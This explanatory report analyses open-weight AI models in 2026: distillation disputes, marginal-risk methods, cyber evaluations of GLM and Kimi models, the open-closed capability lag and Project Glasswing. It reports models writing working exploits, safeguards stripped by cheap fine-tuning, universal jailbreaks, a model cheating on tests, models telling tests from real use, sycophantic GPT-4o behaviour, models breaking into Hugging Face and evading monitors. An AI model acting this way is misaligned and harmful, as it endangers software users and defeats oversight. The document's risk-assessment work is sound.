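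Up to mid-2026, there was little sign that open models had reduced overall investment. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga thinks cheaper AI increased total demand so much that the industry needed more chips. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious, estimating that a 10% price cut increases use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so spending hardly changes. Better models and new uses probably explain more of the growth. Nobody can observe how much companies would have invested without open competitors, and K3, the strongest challenge so far, came too late to affect these figures.

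Lambert agrees with Ball that open models slow investment at the frontier but welcomes the result. In Lambert's view, more businesses can afford AI, a few companies have less power over it, and society gets more time to deal with new abilities. They therefore disagree mostly about whether faster progress at the frontier is worth having.

### Copying through distillation

A competitor can shorten a developer's lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. In the invented example, cutting the lead from twelve months to six costs the original developer $600 million if it earns no profit after the lead ends. The copier pays at most the normal fee for the answers. Closed developers can distil each other's models too, but when the copier publishes its weights, any host can sell the copied abilities and prices fall further.

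In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Ball and Lambert disagree about much else, but both think distillation cannot explain most of K3's ability.

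There is a technical reason to doubt that copying answers is enough. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations the original reached, but its own mistakes lead it into different ones. Suppose it has a small chance ε of going wrong at each step of a task. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one over ten steps, but a 63% chance over a hundred. The original model's trial-and-error training included recovering from mistakes, while the imitator's training mostly showed the original succeeding. Developers can also hide the original's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material for copying it. These obstacles make catching up harder but don't prevent it, because a competitor can distil a model first and then add its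 own trial-and-error training.

Stout wants closed developers to deal with the problem themselves, since they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions. He argues that government restrictions on open models would instead protect these companies from the results of their own poor security. His argument makes sense for fraud, though the 24,000 accounts suggest it is hard to detect. Distillation also has many legitimate uses, so a broad ban would hurt companies like Thinking Machines that learn from models anyone may download.

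### The industry's appeals to Washington

American technology companies addressed the same issues in an open letter on 24 July, a week after K3's debut. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. The letter had 25 signatories at first. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 that day, and Microsoft reported more than 270 by 3 August.

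Many of the letter's signatories would profit from cheap models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that hosts need, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Box, ServiceNow and Replit put AI into their own products, so cheaper models cut their costs. Mistral publishes its own models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has put money into OpenRouter, which earns a fee when customers buy credits to use models. OpenAI also signed, despite Ball's warning a week earlier. It sells closed models and publishes open ones, and nothing in the letter would stop it from doing both. Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25 signatories.

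These interests do not make the letter wrong, and closed developers have just as much reason to exaggerate the dangers of free competing models. The letter's claim that open weights lower costs has good support. There is less evidence for its claim that they create competition in chips and cloud computing, where some of the signatories are already very strong. More public money for computing, similar to what Azoulay and colleagues recommend, would help newcomers, but much of it would probably go to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

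On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It stressed that these models lower AI costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies often buy AI to put into their products, so, like Box and ServiceNow, they have an interest in keeping it cheap.

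The July letter acknowledges that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but calls for protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can recall published weights, so protections introduced after harm occurs could restrict only later releases.

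## How to measure the risk that an open release adds

A developer that does not want to wait for demonstrated harm has to estimate, before publication, how much harm its release would add. Researchers call this the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before language models existed, so some of the people who use an open model for fraud would have managed without it. For one kind of misuse over a stated period,

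$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

where each R is the expected harm. Only one of the two futures ever happens, so nobody can measure both terms, and most of the work goes into estimating the one that can't be observed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for measuring the risk that an open release adds, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had added risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. One of them had found that an open model gave accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was on the public internet, and two experiments from early 2024 found that language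 models gave people no significant advantage over a web search in collecting it.

Such findings go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The six steps applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the case of automated search for software flaws in early 2024. Repeating the assessment with evidence from 2026 shows how the method works and how quickly its result can change.

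An assessor first defines the threat by naming the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. For example, a criminal group without state backing might use an open model to find an unknown flaw in common software, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in) and hold a hospital's records to ransom. An intelligence agency would need a separate analysis because it already employs people who can do this. Malware writing would also need its own analysis, although people often group it with the search for flaws under "cyber risk".

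**Existing risk.** The group can already use fuzzers, which have found flaws for decades by feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes, and Metasploit, a free toolkit that helps with both security testing and break-ins. What the group can achieve with these tools depends heavily on its money and skill.

**Existing defences.** Careful organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They run fuzzers on their own software, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.

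In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software vulnerabilities. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low.

The evidence looked different by September 2026, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They found that the model could build working exploits from start to finish on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes one session in which a researcher left the model to examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that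 could read files on a visitor's computer.

**Ease of new defences.** The abilities that help attackers also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. By 2024, Google had used language models to extend its fuzzing of open-source software. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview before comparable models were public, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a hospital that uses the affected software is safer only after the supplier has fixed the flaw and the hospital has installed the fix.

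Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's point is strongest for large software suppliers, whose fixes reach millions of customers, while Papadatos's better describes the hospital.

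**Uncertainty and assumptions.** In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from this threat to be "low", on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, spend money on using them, and not lose ground as models improved. Organisations in Anthropic's programme had better tools than criminals for several months, but most hospitals were not in it, and everybody can now use GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability. The 2024 verdict therefore no longer holds. The marginal risk has probably risen, though nobody has shown by how much.

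Kapoor and colleagues say the framework is not enough on its own to determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of holding the model back. It also covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, so it cannot be used to assess accidents or harms that nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues give an example of an accident in which a firm fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its safety training.

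### Testing what an adversary could make of the weights

Most risk assessments start by testing what a model can do, which Zhang calls the dominant method for identifying risks. For a closed model, it makes sense to test the product as customers will use it, with its filters, monitoring and trained refusals. The same test can be badly misleading for an open model, because users can leave out the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo the safeguards inside any model.

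Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do. They distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users don't need the skills of the other groups, because one capable team can publish an altered copy for everyone. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which a small criminal group could easily afford. But Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from frontier open models, because the hardware is expensive.

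An ordinary test of the published model shows the least it could do for a malicious user. In a worst-case evaluation, testers estimate the most it could do by adapting the model for a particular misuse, as an attacker would, and measuring the result. The estimate may still be too low, because real attackers may have more time or invent better techniques years later.

An early example is OpenAI's testing of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers made versions of the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open models and with closed ones. The adapted model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but OpenAI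 concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

The study compared the adapted model with o3 to test whether it crossed a fixed threshold, and with other open models to test how much risk the release would add. The weakness is that OpenAI designed the test, chose the threshold and graded its own model. A mistake would also have been hard to correct, because the model later reached more than 3 million downloads a month, by Casper and colleagues' count.

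In 2026, SaferAI tested whether Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was able and willing to do offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, and its performance was only a few months behind that of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", since a slightly weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

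When a closed model refuses a task, outsiders cannot measure how capable it is at that task, so they depend on its developer for that half of the comparison with an open model. A model that refuses nothing has few safeguards left to remove, but further training could still make it more capable. A complete worst-case test therefore has to measure the effects of both removing safeguards and training the model further.

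Other testers examined GLM-5.2's skill more closely. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines, as an attacker could. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers short technical tasks, attacks with several stages and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, three of which required it to chain several steps and adapt when its first approach failed. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and another open model four to seven months behind closed ones.

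Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October, the model succeeded in multistage attacks but broke instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A tester who counts correct answers without checking how the model reached them will overrate it. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release.

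### Choosing what to compare the model with

GLM-5.3 looks harmless or alarming depending on what it is compared with. Vonk describes the two tests Anthropic used. In one, models tried to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. In the other, they had 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs.

| GLM-5.3 compared with | Who could use the other model | Chrome test: successes in 410 attempts | Open-source test: success rate |
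|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Selected organisations | 50 against 56 | 4% against 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Paying customers | – | 4% against 0% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Anyone | – | 4% against 0% |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed about equally well. If the 410 attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time by chance. But the right baseline for a given threat is what the people behind it could already use. The criminal group in the earlier example could not get Mythos Preview, but it could download GLM-5.2, which failed every task on the second test. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with closed frontier models could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that it added almost nothing.

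That baseline should include closed models that criminals can use by getting round the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and testers at the non-profit Far.ai have since got past the safeguards of two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These prompts defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, though xAI and Google can at least patch their models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.AI, which develops GLM-5.3. However, Fasano and colleagues could cite CAISI, which twelve days earlier had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

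Comparing a model with ordinary tools requires a different kind of experiment. Two groups of equally skilled people would get the same targets and the same amount of time, with one group using the open model and the other using fuzzers and a search engine. The difference in their results would give an estimate of how much the model helps people like them. These experiments are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and Tse and colleagues say most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with other tools. In June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations for attacks.

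### Harms on record

The clearest evidence of actual harm from open models concerns sexual imagery. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues examined a related abuse that existed before open models, the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 of them, all of women.

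Open models made the abuse easier. Someone can tailor a model to one victim and share it, and people with no technical skill can then use it, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, at a time when they still rated the risk from automated flaw-finding as low. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that authorities and websites could still act against versions built for abuse and against the images themselves.

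The record for text models is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of them to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found some variants trained specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that such models are available, but not how many people use them to do harm. Some users have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse, as Hugging Face did when investigating a break-in.

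Bengio and colleagues say that scams, blackmail and other abuses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Much of the evidence about cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Only developers of closed models have the records behind these analyses, so counting known incidents would tend to make closed models look more dangerous than open ones.

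Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays an argument from Nathan Lambert that points to the lack of incidents. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which Lambert thinks weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims often do not know which tools an intruder used, and a serious attack can take months to prepare. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that investigators discover an attack within a month and publicly link it to the right model. Even after three such attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

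$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Across most plausible values, a few quiet weeks are weak evidence, and a quiet year would be stronger evidence.

Records also measure total harm, not marginal risk. If police find that a blackmailer used an open image model, they do not know whether he would otherwise have used Photoshop, paid someone else to make the images or given up. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often an abuse occurred before and after a release, if victims and police reported it consistently throughout.

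### How small increases accumulate

Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of some misuse by 10% over the level that the previous release left behind. Starting from a risk of $R_0$, the risk after ten releases is

$$R_{10} = R_0 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 2.6\,R_0$$

A rule that allows any release adding less than 15% to the existing risk would approve ten successive releases that each added 5%, although together they would raise the risk to about 1.6 times its starting level. Ten releases that each added 20%, which the rule would not allow, would raise it to about 6.2 times. The ten approved models might come from ten different companies, and each could truthfully say that its contribution was small.

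Tse and colleagues recognise this danger and ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. Yet they also propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, arguing that these add less risk. Because the frontier keeps rising, an ability that required an outside audit one year could qualify for the lighter checks two years later, even though it would be just as useful for attacking a hospital that had not improved its defences. Their framework partly addresses this with "red lines", outcomes so serious that a model that crosses one should not be released at all.

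An assessor can also fix the baseline at a date, which catches the accumulated risk that the other rule misses. In the example, a regulator might compare every model with what was available on 1 January 2026 and refuse any that raised the risk more than 50% above its level on that date. The first four releases would pass, because together they raise the risk to 1.46 times its starting level. The fifth would fail, because it brings the total to 1.61 times.

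However, the regulator would then be refusing the fifth developer largely because of the models the first four had released, which would still be in circulation. The refusal would also achieve little if a developer abroad published a similar model the next month. A careful assessment would report both baselines, because the fixed one is better for a government that wants to track total risk and the moving one is better for estimating what a single release changes.

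Defences improve as well. If they cut the expected harm by 5% between one release and the next, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 1.55 instead of 2.6:

$$(1.1 \times 0.95)^{10} \approx 1.55$$

Defences would have to cut it by about 9% each time to keep the total steady. A writer for Lawfare argues that governments should put most of their effort into defences, because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". That is a good reason to spend more on security, which would also help against human hackers and the misuse of closed models, but it is less reason to ignore the next release, since a model can be downloaded in hours and better security takes years to reach small organisations.

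The arithmetic also makes progress look smoother than it is. Ten models with nearly the same abilities would add much less than ten times the risk that the first one added, because whoever wanted the ability would already have it. At other times, a single release adds most of the risk. GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of the open-source tasks, and its successor succeeded at 4%. A rule based on percentage increases cannot measure this change, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. According to Vonk, Anthropic interprets the result as crossing a threshold. Regulators who rely on percentages would need a separate test for abilities that no earlier open model had.

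### Whether openness makes loss of control more likely

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. Some researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' and users' wishes and nobody can stop it. Kapoor and colleagues mention takeover by AI as a speculative scenario and set it aside. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that openness has this effect. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they still count it among their red lines.

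The main argument that openness does add to this risk is that a developer cannot correct every copy of a published model. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this for every copy of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that the flaws products inherit from an open model could include an ability to deceive monitoring systems.

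The most capable models are closed, so the first system that its developer cannot control may well be closed too. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which still had sole control of their weights. Open weights also help outsiders look for dangerous tendencies. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

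The lack of evidence that Tse and colleagues cite offers little reassurance. Nobody monitors most copies of open models, so such evidence would be hard to collect, and Z.AI, which helped write the framework, has a commercial interest in the answer. But the argument about correction is also limited, because it assumes that a closed developer notices the problem, is willing to withdraw a product that earns it money, and still has the model only on its own servers. A closed model that had copied its own weights to other machines would be about as hard to recall as a published one.

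## The delay before open models catch up, and how it can be used

An open model that can break into software adds little risk if everyone who uses that software has already repaired it. Defenders have a chance to make these repairs when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model first. The developer gives selected defenders early access, they use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and some months later an open-weight model matches it. The capability lag is the time between the closed model reaching the ability and the open one matching it.

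The lag helps only if defenders repair systems faster than open developers catch up. In an invented example, defenders start work on the day the closed model gains the ability. They have repaired 60% of the vulnerable systems by month 4 and 85% by month 7. If F(t) is the share they have repaired after t months and L is the lag, the share still exposed when the open model arrives is

$$E = 1 - F(L)$$

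Extending the lag from four months to seven reduces the share of exposed systems from 40% to 15%. Defenders would gain just as much by repairing 85% of systems within four months. But if repairs had stopped at 60% because the remaining owners never install updates, three more months would not protect any more systems.

### How AISI measured the lag

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,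 both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, leaving it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. In similar earlier tests on open models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months.

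The open models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

| Models compared | Average cost of a short task that both always solved | Cost of one long run on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

AISI did not tune the open models to perform at their best, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-run company's network. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of the long task. AISI also gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

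The July study's biggest limit is that it could not show how soon an open model would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Those jumps were some of the largest AISI had seen, and the open models in the study matched closed models from before them.

### A wider gap on exploits

Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with the newest closed models and found it well behind. One test gave the models 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code and scored how far each got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution,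 which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An average score can therefore make a cheap, unreliable model look safer than it is. On a defended network, however, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

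The two institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from the Chrome test alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that ordinary customers cannot freely use.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

The K3 evaluation measured the gap between open and closed models in scores, while AISI's earlier study measured it in months. When closed models improve suddenly, the gap in scores widens immediately, but nobody knows the lag in months until an open model makes the same improvement. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, this took less than five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would publish the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks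 later, and in Anthropic's exploit tests that model came close to Mythos Preview.

How a developer trains its model also matters. The Decoder suggests that K3 was strong on general tests but weak on exploits because Moonshot distilled it from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests and so keep them out of the copied data. This explanation depends on an accusation of distillation that Moonshot has not confirmed. Even if the explanation is right, blocking those requests offers limited protection, because Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 another way, by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments.

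How far a single model appears to lag can also depend on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many hacking tests. The index puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but fewer than the leading models completed. GLM-5.3 seems to be closer to the frontier in writing exploits than in hacking generally.

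Estimates of general ability vary about as much. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, but only four months behind in hacking. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate using the same index. In biology, SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models, but a single comparison cannot show a trend.

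In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot's model, released in October, did about as well as a closed model from June, and AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

| Open model | What the tests covered | Who measured it | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 months |
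| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Many hacking tests combined | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder simulated networks | AISI | 4 months |

Most of these figures compare release dates, which are not always the dates that matter to defenders. Moonshot did not publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until November, so defenders had about five months before anyone could run the model without supervision. A lag measured when a new open model comes out also grows by a month every month until a better open model appears.

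Closed models have since improved again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both closed OpenAI models had broken into its most secure simulated network in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had no deliberately planted way in. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model will probably be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

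### What Project Glasswing achieved

The best-known attempt to use the lag is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. The model found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, as well as decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg.

Anthropic was alone with this ability for only about two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available to customers from 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. From then until GLM-5.3, defenders' head start depended on safeguards that OpenAI could enforce because its model was closed.

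Finding flaws protects users only once they have the fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this risk in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the update reaches users, and the researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn those changes into an attack on the version people were still using.

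The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much.

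The experiment shows that the risk in the invented example would extend beyond the 40% of systems exposed when an open model arrives at month 4. Each new fix would reveal another flaw to anyone with the model, and users would be exposed until they had the update. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. They recommend that suppliers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, shorten the testing period, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

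### Whether restricting access bought any time

*Model Panic*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, argues that Glasswing restricted access to the Mythos model but not to the ability to find software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. They ran many models in parallel, which Aisle compared to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that its system Fugu matched Mythos by a similar method. In June, Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

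This is good evidence that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find flaws. The evidence is weaker for building exploits, which is more dangerous. GLM-5.2 failed all of Anthropic's open-source exploit tasks, and in July neither it nor K3 could achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws. Vidoc and Aisle also had skilled staff to organise the search and check the results, which a small criminal group might not. An open model seems to have taken months rather than weeks to catch up at building complete exploits.

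Restricting access also kept out many defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to this problem, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools as much as a few selected companies do. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. A volunteer who maintains one of those projects could run the open model without applying for access, but an attacker could run it too and would not have to fix the flaws it found.

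Z.AI gave selected security partners access during the two weeks before it published the weights. Firefox, which updates weekly, could ship two updates in that time, but many hospitals take far longer to test and install one. Open developers can therefore also give security partners early access, but to protect the slowest users they would have to wait much longer before publishing the weights.

Nathan Lambert doubts that the delay mattered as much as its supporters say. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed after the release of GLM-5.3. Later that month, a wave of critical flaws was disclosed, which became known as Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" may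 not describe an expensive period of repair across the whole industry. Lambert still thinks people will muddle through.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of that claim because, by the time Z.AI published it, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview and other models to look for flaws. Few attacks in September might mean that the danger had been small all along, or that some of the repairs made in those months had worked. The case for delay is strongest where defenders can show that they used the time, so Glasswing's participants could help settle the dispute by publishing how many of the 10,000 flaws they found suppliers have fixed, and how many users have the fixes.

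### Adapting society to abilities that will spread

Stopping dangerous abilities from spreading gets harder with time, because each year more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed a complementary approach called adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can discourage harmful uses, block them before they do damage, or limit and repair the damage afterwards.

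In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the months before an AI ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Since the cost of reproducing an ability keeps falling, a government that tried to prevent its spread forever would need ever more intrusive controls over computing. Toner would rather governments accept that the buffer will end and prepare for that.

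In computer security, much of the preparation is ordinary work that organisations have put off. A hospital can keep copies of its records offline so a ransomware gang cannot lock all of them. It can also separate medical equipment from the office network and replace software that no longer receives updates. These measures are worth paying for even if the forecasts about open models prove wrong.

Biology is harder because it has no equivalent of a weekly software update. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with a group that had only the internet. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one and requires materials, so companies that make custom DNA can check what customers order and who they are. Health authorities can test sewage for unfamiliar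 pathogens, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and pay vaccine makers to keep spare capacity.

Many of these measures take years. A government that starts building vaccine capacity when a closed model gains a dangerous biological ability will not finish within seven months. It has to begin before any model has the ability, or closed developers and governments have to find a way to make the lag much longer.

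The people who must adapt to AI models are often not those who profit from them. A developer earns money or attention from a release, while a hospital has to pay for new equipment and a volunteer spends weekends fixing old code. Developers could help by giving such people free access and paying for repairs as well as searches, but a company that gives away its weights may have little income. Software suppliers can pay for faster updates and pass the cost on to customers. Governments are the most likely source of money for public hospitals and for sewage testing, which benefits everyone but no single customer has reason to buy.

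A DNA manufacturer that pays for careful screening can lose orders to one that does not. A law requiring every manufacturer to screen would remove that disadvantage within one country, but buyers could still order from abroad. Manufacturers that screen therefore have an interest in international rules.

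## Safeguards that still work after the weights are published

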